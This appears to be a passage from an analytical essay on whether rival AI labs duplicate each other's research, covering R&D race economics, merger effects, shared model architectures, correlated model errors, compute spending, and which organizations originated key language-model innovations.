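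Rivalry can also lead a firm to abandon a project it would otherwise have pursued. Kamien and Schwartz's *Risky R & D with Rivalry* (1974) models a firm that doesn't know what its competitors are working on and gets nothing if one of them finishes first. For example, a project that costs 25 and has a 30% chance of earning 100 is worth starting, but if the firm sees a 30% risk that a competitor will finish first, the expected reward falls from 30 to 21, which is less than the cost. When labs are secretive, several might avoid an approach because each wrongly assumes that another is far along with it.

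Hopenhayn and Squintani cite a 2013 study by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, which found that the benefits of research to society are about twice those to the firm that pays for it. Companies can do too little research across the economy as a whole, as economists often conclude from such estimates, while one race still has too many entrants. If success in the example with 19 firms were worth 200 to society but still only 100 to the winners, the best number of attempts would rise only from six to seven, and 19 firms would still enter. These spillovers would raise the net value of the 19 attempts from 5 to 105, but the planner's seven attempts would have a net value of 149.

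These opposing forces make a merger's effect hard to predict. *Mergers and Innovation Portfolios* (Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar, 2019) finds that a merger moves investment from the project more profitable for the firms to the alternative. Consumers gain if the firms were keeping a larger share of the benefits from the more profitable project than from the alternative, and lose if the firms were keeping a smaller share.

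Letina expects a merger to reduce the variety of approaches that firms try. In his model, only one approach works, each is equally likely to be the one, and they differ only in cost. Suppose there are ten approaches, a sole winner earns 100, and two winners earn 30 each. Two competing firms would both develop any approach that costs less than 3, only one would develop each approach that costs between 3 and 10, and neither would develop the rest. Because customers also benefit from an invention, some approaches that cost more than 10 would still be worth developing for society. A merger raises the remaining firms' profits from their existing products, so they have less to gain from developing an expensive approach that might replace those products.

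The US government has acted on this concern. In 1998 the Justice Department, with the Pentagon's support, blocked a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman that would have reduced the number of companies supplying military aircraft and electronic systems from three to two. According to Letina, officials mainly feared that two companies would try fewer approaches than three. They were less worried about how much the companies would spend on innovation, since most of the money came from the Pentagon. Letina adds that his result may not hold if a merger makes the firms more efficient. A merger of AI labs would be meant to do this by pooling chips and sharing results.

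## How similar the work of today's frontier labs is

Outsiders can't see the labs' experiments, so they use published recipes, the behavior of finished models, release dates and spending to infer how much the labs repeat one another's work. Since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep most of their recipes secret, the best evidence on recipes comes from companies, many of them Chinese, that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

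### Shared parts in the recipes

The leading language models are all transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. The main component of a transformer is attention, which lets the model draw on other parts of a text when it processes a word. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei, who knows one lab's secret methods, writing in 2025 of "the basic Transformer architecture that all of today's models use".

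The overall design of large language models has changed little since 2019. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka finds OpenAI's GPT-2 from that year structurally similar to DeepSeek V3 (2024) and Meta's Llama 4 (2025). Developers have changed how models keep track of word order, made attention use less memory and replaced one of the functions inside the network. Most models now also use a mixture of experts, activating only a few of their many subnetworks for each word. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 has this basic structure.

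Some of the similarity is deliberate. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reports that Meta's first Llama model combined choices from earlier papers, and that later developers widely used Llama as a base. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* says that the Chinese company Moonshot AI openly based its Kimi K2 model on DeepSeek's architecture and enlarged it to a trillion parameters. In February 2026 another Chinese developer, Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), used DeepSeek's sparse attention, which draws on only some of the earlier text, in its GLM-5 model.

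Labs kept borrowing from one another through the year. Raschka (2026) notes in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro kept the 69 layers that use Moonshot's own type of attention and switched the other 24 to DeepSeek's sparse attention. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines attention designs from both DeepSeek and Moonshot. None of these companies had to rediscover what a rival had already published, so the parts their models share are poor evidence of duplicated research.

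DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also go through the same pre-training and post-training stages, but they use different methods. Moonshot invented a new optimizer because training became unstable at a trillion parameters, and Z.ai developed its own reinforcement learning framework.

The clearest differences are in attention. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven of the strongest open-weight models as of September 22, 2026. Some compress the information that attention stores, and others skip blocks of text or mix in layers that carry a running summary forward. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 60 layers that use only nearby text and 10 that use the full text. The survey doesn't rank these designs or claim that any of them makes a model better.

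The labs' recent designs all address much the same problem. According to Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, the open-weight releases of spring 2026 concentrated on handling long texts more efficiently, because models that reason at length or carry out long tasks keep more text in memory. Several companies trying different methods on the same problem are exploring to some extent, since one method may work better than another. But their designs, like the 81 polyamides made by DuPont's chemists, are variations on one approach, and they would all fail if a larger transformer with more training could not reach AGI.

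Architecture may also be the less important part of the recipe. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that changes to the core learning method have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the transformer and one correction to how developers balance model size against data. Its author attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, including material that companies pay experts to write. The author has never trained a language model and presents the figures as guesses. If they are roughly right, published architectures show only the less important part of the recipe, and labs could differ greatly in the data they keep secret, or spend heavily to duplicate each other's.

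### Similar mistakes and similar answers

Researchers can test how similar closed models are by comparing their answers, without knowing how the models were trained. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They excluded questions both models got right because any two accurate models will agree on those.

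One dataset came from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question has three wrong options, so when two models both answered wrong, they would have picked the same option a third of the time by chance. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. The other dataset came from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which have ten options. Chance agreement there would be 12.7%, and the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time.

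Kim and colleagues then looked at what made models agree more. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. But if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their expected agreement rose by about 13 points, to roughly 74%. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added about 7 points and sharing a base architecture about 8, compared with 5 for the same increase in accuracy. More accurate models therefore tended to share more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also cite Goel and others, who used a different measure and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

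Comparing the models with random guessing exaggerates their similarity, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people might choose the same ones. Errors in the answer key would also exaggerate it, because accurate models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. The study predates the strongest models of 2026, and it uses multiple-choice questions that today's models mostly answer correctly.

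Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 resumes against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interview. Part of that gap is reasonable, since every employer should turn down an unsuitable applicant. But using different models gave the employers much less variety than independent judgments would have.

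The evidence on open-ended questions is more disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto, and collected 50 responses per model for each. A program scored responses from different models as having an average similarity in meaning of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote, but they could not check this because of the secrecy around training.

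Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that Jiang and colleagues had compared these scores with a baseline of answers to unrelated requests, which naturally score very low. Answers to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas to the same request scored above 0.8, the original study's threshold for convergence. The original responses passed it two to three times as often, so some similarity remained unexplained. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the published evidence doesn't establish the effect, though it may still be real.

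Kim and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and asking differently made the answers more diverse. They had no human answers for comparison, but they cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that found models' answers on creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's answers do.

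Similar answers from different labs' models are weak evidence of whether the labs repeat each other's experiments. Two labs could do different research and still produce models with the same blind spots, because both trained on the same web pages. Correlated mistakes on tests are a stronger reason to take seriously the risk that every approach shares a hidden flaw, but they don't measure how likely the labs' research programs are to fail together.

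### Labs founded on other approaches

Only research on other kinds of AI can protect against a flaw in language models. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. He thinks that predicting text cannot produce human-level intelligence, and he wants to build "world models" that learn how their surroundings behave, largely from video. Before he left, his group at Meta trained such a model on more than a million hours of video. After training on another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide a robot arm to pick up and place objects it had not seen before.

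David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which became publicly known in early 2026. He favors systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human writing. AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and shogi this way, by playing against itself. Most of the tasks people want from AGI lack the clear rules and unambiguous winner of a game, so it is unclear how far the method extends.

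A less radical alternative comes from the startup Inception, which introduced its Mercury models in February 2025. These models start with a rough version of a whole passage and refine it in several steps, instead of writing one word after another. The company claimed speeds above 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) a second on standard Nvidia chips, with quality close to that of the big labs' small, fast models. Google showed an experimental model of the same kind three months later, so established labs can pursue unusual designs too.

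Some of these efforts are more independent of the mainstream than others. Mercury still learns from human text and would probably suffer if that data stopped producing gains, while Silver's and LeCun's approaches might not. None of the systems described here can handle nearly as wide a range of tasks as a leading language model, and the results behind Silver's and LeCun's companies came from their earlier employers. The results are evidence that the ideas work in narrow settings. The companies add real variety to the research, though they have much less money than the largest labs spend.

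Having little money can encourage a lab to try different approaches. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that a lab short of compute has a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while a frontier lab may stick to a proven recipe because its failed training runs cost much more. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute and finances of AI companies, also points out that small labs often cannot afford to test whether an idea works at scale.

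### How quickly rivals follow

Release dates are another sign of overlap. The clearest recent case is reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI was the first to release one publicly, and the others followed within half a year.

| Lab | First public reasoning model | Date | Months after OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | – |
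| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 20, 2024 | 2.3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 19, 2024 | 3.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 5.4 |

DeepSeek released the full R1 model, with its weights and a paper on the method, on January 20, 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

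The dates don't measure how long each lab needed to work out the method. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If so, Anthropic spent most of its five months on something other than discovering the idea, such as preparing a product. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real lead was longer than the table shows.

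A short gap also has two opposite explanations. The rivals may already have been working on the same idea, in which case several labs paid for the same discovery (duplication). Or they may have started after OpenAI showed that the idea worked, and so avoided part of the cost (spillover).

Releases can also bunch together for reasons unrelated to research. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists ten open-weight model releases between January 27 and February 17, 2026, including two on February 12 from the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the ten came from Chinese companies, which may have wanted to release their models before the Lunar New Year on February 17.

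### How knowledge leaves a lab

Knowing that a product exists can help a rival, as with the transistor. Epoch AI gives a more recent example from biology. After DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 greatly improved predictions of protein structure, a small academic team built its own version, RoseTTAFold, with only a rough description of AlphaFold 2's design. Within seven months, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, using perhaps half as much compute.

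Papers carry more detail, but the leading companies publish less of it than they used to. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size and the mix of its training text. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the size, data, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Other developers have moved in both directions. Epoch AI reports that after DeepSeek released R1 openly, several Chinese companies released open models too, including Baidu, which had been committed to closed ones. Alibaba keeps its best models closed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open models in a 2024 essay, but by April 2026 Meta was moving toward closed releases while promising open versions eventually.

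Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, and Epoch AI notes that they move both to and from the leading labs. Some have left OpenAI for smaller labs such as Mistral in France, while the richest labs recruit from universities and weaker competitors. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so hiring doesn't necessarily help the labs that are behind.

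Open weights let rivals, including the frontier labs, study and build on a finished model, and the accompanying reports often explain its design. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. The gap on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores averages 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This gap in ability depends on compute as well as knowledge. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes around three months, so a technique could leak in a week and still take months to appear in a competitor's model.

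A company can also send a rival's strong model a very large number of questions and train on the answers, which people in the industry loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to Claude, and counted more than 13 million exchanges in MiniMax's case. Epoch AI calculates that even 10 million exchanges could contain about 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass on much of R1's ability to smaller models.

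How much ability distillation transfers depends on the size of the smaller model. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, while models distilled from it with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1% and 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for a good part of a tenfold disadvantage in compute, but not all of it. A lab that uses distillation still needs to run its own reinforcement learning to get broad reasoning ability, and the owner of the strongest model can refuse to sell access.

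Distillation would also explain some of the similar answers that Jiang and colleagues found. If one lab trains on another's outputs, their models may share more phrases and mistakes even though the labs duplicate less research.

### Where the research compute goes

Duplication could be large in the work labs do outside final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million (9.6%) went to the final training runs of its released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models.

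These figures are uncertain because Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of that year. The documents separated "training" from "research", but nobody outside OpenAI knows how it divided the two. Epoch AI also had to estimate the size of the training runs. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, so the conclusion that most of the money went elsewhere is more reliable than the exact percentage.

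Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two smaller companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. MiniMax spent $141 million over the period covered, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research and development compute and 12.3% of Z.ai's. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, though they call this a lower bound.

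These companies provide a rough test of spillover. If a follower could learn everything it needed from the leaders, it would skip the experiments and put nearly all its compute into final runs. MiniMax puts a larger share into final runs than OpenAI, as spillover would predict, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and both followers still use most of their compute for other things. Either much of the knowledge doesn't leak, or a lab has to run many tests of its own before it can use what leaks. We can't tell which from estimates that cover only three companies and have wide margins of error.

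Newer figures are larger but less detailed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. It estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, three uses the filing doesn't separate. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Nobody has published a breakdown showing whether final runs still take about a tenth.

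### From overlap to waste

Sharing experiments could save more than sharing final runs. Suppose five labs each spend $5 billion on research and development compute, with 10% going to final runs. Paying for one lab's final runs instead of all five would save $2 billion of the $25 billion total, or 8%. If half of each lab's remaining compute went to the same experiments, running those once would save another $9 billion, or 36%. If only a tenth did, the saving would be $1.8 billion, or 7%. No public evidence shows whether the true fraction is closer to a tenth or a half.

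Published recipes can't show how much money the labs waste by duplicating each other's work, because they contain only the ideas that survived. Suppose four labs separately test the same unsuccessful idea, spend $50 million each and drop it. If the failure was already clear after one lab's test, the other three tests wasted $150 million. Had each lab tested a different unsuccessful idea, the same spending would have ruled out four ideas instead of one. The released models would look the same in both cases, and companies rarely publish failed experiments, so an outsider couldn't tell which had happened. Measuring the waste would require comparing the internal records of several labs and deciding which repeated tests had caught a mistake and so counted as replication.

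The case for merging the labs to save money is strongest if they have found the same secret improvements, and the case for merging to speed up progress is strongest if they have found different ones. Amodei wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds improvements that make training more efficient, many by a factor of around 1.2 and a few by much more, but he didn't say whether the companies find the same ones. Suppose five labs each have two secret improvements, all compatible and each worth a factor of 1.2. If every lab has the same two, a merged program would save the expense of finding them five times, but its training would be no more efficient than each lab's already is, at 1.44 times the original efficiency. If all ten are different, the labs haven't repeated any discoveries, and a merged program could combine the improvements for a factor of 6.2.

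## Which organizations originated the key innovations in language models

Outsiders can't compare the labs' secret improvements, but they can trace published innovations by author and date. This record shows how often one lab has built on a rival's idea and how many of the ideas came from organizations that nobody proposes to merge.

### The count up to 2023

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, traced the techniques behind the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023. They took techniques from a survey of the field and credited each one to the companies named on the earliest paper that introduced it. Then they read the papers on the ten models and recorded which techniques each developer had used. This left 26 innovations that had at least one company author and appeared in at least one of the models.

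| Company | Innovations originated | Times adopted | Share of possible adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 14 | 55 | 39% |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | 38% |
| Meta | 3 | 13 | 43% |

The last column divides each company's adoptions by ten times its number of innovations, since ten models could have used each one. By this measure the three companies are nearly equal. Google led because it originated more techniques, and other developers were no more likely to adopt a Google technique than one from OpenAI or Meta. Cottier and colleagues credit the other four innovations to DeepMind, Nvidia, Baidu and Zhuiyi Technology, a little-known company in Shenzhen. They counted DeepMind separately because it ran largely independently of Google until it merged with Google Brain, Google's other main AI lab, in 2023.

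Google's 14 innovations came from fewer people than one might expect. Five come from two papers, and Noam Shazeer is an author of the papers behind nine. OpenAI's five came from an organization that averaged only 31 publishing authors a year. The data contain 163 publications from OpenAI and 10,094 from Google, so OpenAI produced about three of these innovations per hundred publications and Google about one per 700. This comparison is rough, because five is a small number and OpenAI published selectively, but it suggests that headcount explains little about which organizations originated the innovations.

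Cottier and colleagues ask readers to treat the count with particular caution, because the choice of innovations, origins and models is somewhat arbitrary. If they had left out prompting for in-context learning (showing a model a few examples in its instructions), Meta would have overtaken OpenAI, so that one innovation must account for at least seven of OpenAI's 19 adoptions. They had to leave out GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 because the developers had disclosed too little, and none of the ten remaining models came from OpenAI or Anthropic. They also dropped some techniques whose origins nobody could trace. Weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, goes back at least to a 1943 mathematics paper.

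Cottier and colleagues wanted to compare companies, so they excluded innovations whose authors all worked at universities, such as the Adam optimizer, a rule for adjusting the weights during training. This is the largest omission from their count, which therefore cannot show how much of the field's progress came from industry. The full dataset, Epoch's *Origin and occurrence of LLM innovations* (2023), includes these innovations. The exclusion rule also produces some odd results. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced a way to keep the signals inside a network in a stable range. All three worked at the University of Toronto, but Geoffrey Hinton also had a post at Google, so the technique counts as Google's. Jimmy Ba also co-invented Adam, which is excluded.

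### Twenty innovations and who used them first

The table adds academic work and later advances. The last column lists the first organization known to have built the idea into a model that was large or widely used for its time. Those entries involve judgment, and a secretive lab may have done so earlier.

| Innovation | First published | Originator | First to use it at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts (activates only part of the network) | 1991; modern version 2017 | MIT and University of Toronto; Google | Google (2017) |
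| Attention | 2014 | Université de Montréal and Jacobs University Bremen | Google, translation system (2016) |
| Adam optimizer | 2014 | Universities of Amsterdam and Toronto | Google, translation system (2016) |
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into word fragments) | 2015 | University of Edinburgh | OpenAI, GPT-2 (2019) |
| Layer normalization | 2016 | University of Toronto, one author also at Google | OpenAI and Google, GPT and BERT (2018) |
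| Transformer | 2017 | Google | Google, translation models (2018) |
| Human-feedback training (rewards answers that people prefer) | 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) |
| Decoder-only Transformer (the design behind GPT) | 2018 | Google | OpenAI, GPT series (from 2018) |
| Scaling laws (predict performance from size, data and compute) | 2020 | OpenAI | OpenAI, GPT-3 (2020) |
| Rotary embeddings (mark word order by rotating vectors) | 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology | EleutherAI, GPT-J (2021) |
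| Instruction tuning (trains a model to follow requests) | 2021 | Google; OpenAI's version in 2022 | Google (2021) |
| Chain of thought (has the model write out its steps) | 2022 | Google | Google, PaLM (2022) |
| Revised scaling laws | 2022 | DeepMind | DeepMind, Chinchilla (2022) |
| FlashAttention (same result with less memory traffic) | 2022 | Stanford University and University at Buffalo | MosaicML and other open-model developers (2023) |
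| Multi-token prediction (predicts several words ahead) | 2024 | Meta | DeepSeek, V3 (2024) |
| Latent attention (compresses what attention stores) | 2024 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek, V2 (2024) |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 2024 | OpenAI, which kept the method secret | OpenAI, o1 (2024) |
| Muon optimizer | 2024 | Keller Jordan and collaborators outside the big labs | Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 (2025) |
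| DeepSeek sparse attention | 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek, V3.2 (2025) |
| Two companies' attention designs in one model | 2026 | Moonshot AI and Z.ai | Moonshot AI and Z.ai (2026) |

In nine of the 20 rows, the organization that first used the idea at scale was not the one that invented it. This supports the common view that inventing and scaling are separate skills, but only two of the nine ideas passed between large AI companies: the decoder-only Transformer (Google to OpenAI) and multi-token prediction (Meta to DeepSeek). The other seven came from universities, Zhuiyi and Jordan's informal group. Since the table is a selection, these numbers are only a rough guide.

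### The Transformer at Google and the GPT models at OpenAI

Around 2016, several labs wanted to replace recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and so cannot spread the work on it across many processors. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) mentions three earlier attempts that used convolution, a technique best known from image recognition, including one from DeepMind and one from Facebook (now Meta). The paper's own design, Google's Transformer, relied on attention alone. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, its smaller version scored 27.3, against 25.2 for Facebook's network, and used about a third as much training compute.

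These rivals shared a goal but followed different approaches, so they did more than duplicate each other's work. Facebook's translation design lost out, but OpenAI used one part of it, learned position embeddings, in its GPT models. With these embeddings, the model learns how to represent word order. Cottier and colleagues credit them to the Facebook team. Vaswani and colleagues had also tried them and found that they worked about as well as the fixed pattern they had designed.

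Most of the Transformer's other parts came from elsewhere. Attention came from Montréal and Bremen, layer normalization from Toronto, byte-pair encoding from Edinburgh, and the Adam optimizer from Amsterdam and Toronto. The experiments also used little compute. Vaswani and colleagues trained on one machine with eight GPUs, and their largest model took three and a half days. Epoch AI measures algorithmic progress by how much compute a model needs to reach a given level, and it estimates that the Transformer was worth almost two years of progress. Its central estimate is that the compute needed halves every eight months, so two years would amount to a roughly eightfold saving. It warns, though, that its method cannot reliably measure single innovations.

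The original Transformer had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. In January 2018 another Google team, which included Shazeer and Łukasz Kaiser from the first paper, used the decoder alone to write summaries in the style of Wikipedia articles. OpenAI released its first GPT model, also a decoder-only Transformer, that June. It released GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019 and GPT-3, which had 175 billion, in 2020.

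Google invented the Transformer, and by July 2019 it had trained a translation Transformer with 6 billion parameters, four times the size of GPT-2, so the common account that it failed to scale the architecture is only partly right. OpenAI differed by betting on a single model that predicts general text, which it expected to pick up many tasks without special training for each and to keep improving as it grew. Google had the same papers and more money, and its largest language model in 2019 had 11 billion parameters.

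Google and OpenAI drew different conclusions from the Transformer, which is the kind of diversity that defenders of rivalry value. OpenAI could act on its view because Google had published the Transformer and OpenAI had its own budget. A merged lab might have funded the same approach, but there is no way to find out. Still, the episode counts against the idea that the best-informed organization will be the first to see the value of its own invention.

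### Parts from universities and small firms

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced the attention mechanism that later work built on. Earlier translation networks encoded each sentence as a fixed-length list of numbers. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that this was a bottleneck, so they let the network search the original sentence as it wrote each word of the translation. The 26 innovations in the company count exclude both attention and byte-pair encoding because no company employed the researchers who introduced them.

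Byte-pair encoding adapts a data compression algorithm from 1994. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015), Sennrich, Haddow and Birch at Edinburgh began with single letters and repeatedly merged the most frequent pair of neighboring symbols into a new one. In their example, a vocabulary built from *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider* can represent the unseen word *lower* as *low* plus *er*. Another group working on pieces of words at the same time found no significant gain, but its network still handled each word as a single unit of fixed length, while the Edinburgh version let attention move between the pieces. If the other group had been the only one to try, its result might have discouraged everybody else. Research that looks like duplication can be useful when the details differ.

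Experts also misjudged some of these ideas at first. In February 2017, *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, a history of the field, noted that layer normalization had not become as influential as the older batch normalization, and attributed this to the difficulty of putting it into practice. Four months later, the Transformer paper used layer normalization around every component. A research director who funded only batch normalization in early 2017 would have had good reasons, but would have dropped the method that the next generation of language models needed.

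Two small organizations worked with rotary embeddings before the large labs adopted them. Su, Lu and colleagues, all at Zhuiyi, introduced the method in *RoFormer* (2021). EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that trained open models, soon used it in GPT-J. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), EleutherAI's paper on its next model, reports that the group chose rotary embeddings again because they had worked well before. According to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalog of language models, that model appeared in April 2022 with 20 billion parameters. Google's PaLM used the method in the same month, and Meta's first Llama model followed in 2023. Neither Zhuiyi nor EleutherAI could have trained a frontier model, but together they gave the larger labs a method already tested at a useful size.

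Universities now originate a smaller share of innovations in language models. Four of the seven pre-2018 innovations in the table came from universities. Mixture of experts also began at a university, and *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) cites the 1991 paper that introduced it. The version that language models use today came from Google, in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). Of the 13 innovations since 2018, only rotary embeddings, FlashAttention and Muon originated outside the larger AI companies.

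Universities may lack the chips for the experiments that now matter. Small machines are enough for a first test of ideas like FlashAttention and Muon, which make training faster. But an idea whose benefit appears only in models with hundreds of billions of parameters needs a wealthy sponsor from the start.

### How a rival corrected OpenAI's scaling law

In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's error from its size, its training data and its compute. Training a model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. The researchers concluded that *N* should grow as compute to the power 0.73 and *D* as compute to the power 0.27. A developer with ten times as much compute would then build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text.

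Other labs built models of similar proportions. In March 2022, DeepMind published the results of training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. It found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so a lab with ten times as much compute should train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text. DeepMind then tested this rule by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and was trained on nearly five times as much text.

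| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
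| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| LLaMA | Meta | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |

By the formula, Gopher took about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Chinchilla about 5.9 × 10^23, so they cost roughly the same. Chinchilla scored about 68% on a broad exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher. It was also cheaper to run because it was smaller and needed fewer calculations per answer. Epoch AI estimates that the revision was worth 8 to 16 months of progress. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, that is a two- to fourfold reduction in compute.

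DeepMind attributed the disagreement mainly to how OpenAI had set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Researchers later traced much of it to OpenAI's parameter counts, which left out the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents the vocabulary. The omission hardly matters in a large model. EleutherAI, for example, followed the same convention and reported 19.9 billion of its model's 20 billion parameters. But in the small models OpenAI used for its experiments, the embeddings can be a large part of the total, and leaving them out distorted the trend.

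This episode is the clearest evidence that independent replication by a rival can be worth the compute it uses. DeepMind's experiments revisited a question that OpenAI had apparently settled, so someone looking for waste in 2021 might have listed them as duplication. But if a lab is about to use 100 units of compute on a run that would need only 50 under a better rule, finding that rule with fewer than 50 units of experiments saves compute overall, even if the lab applies the rule only once.

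Rivalry did not prevent the mistake from spreading, however. After OpenAI published its rule, several labs trained oversized models, and the correction came only 26 months later. The labs had separate budgets, but their decisions were correlated during that period. A single program could have ordered the same check in 2020 and given all its teams the answer at once, but only if a manager had been willing to use compute on a question that the program's own experts considered closed.

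Labs with the same owner can still check each other's work. DeepMind and Google Brain both belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company, but had different leaders. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected the rule for balancing model size against training data. A week later, Google Brain published PaLM, which used the old proportions because its team had fixed them long before. Poor coordination between the labs reduced the benefit of this independent check, since Google Brain was still spending heavily on a kind of model that DeepMind's correction made obsolete.

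### Simultaneous discovery and unclear origins

Some innovations in the table could be credited to more than one organization. Cottier and colleagues credit instruction tuning to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of 2022, but Google researchers had published a method under that name in September 2021. Crediting Google instead would give it 15 innovations and OpenAI four. Credit for scaling laws is also debatable, because a Baidu team reported in 2017 that errors fall along a predictable curve as data grow. OpenAI later also worked out how to divide a compute budget.

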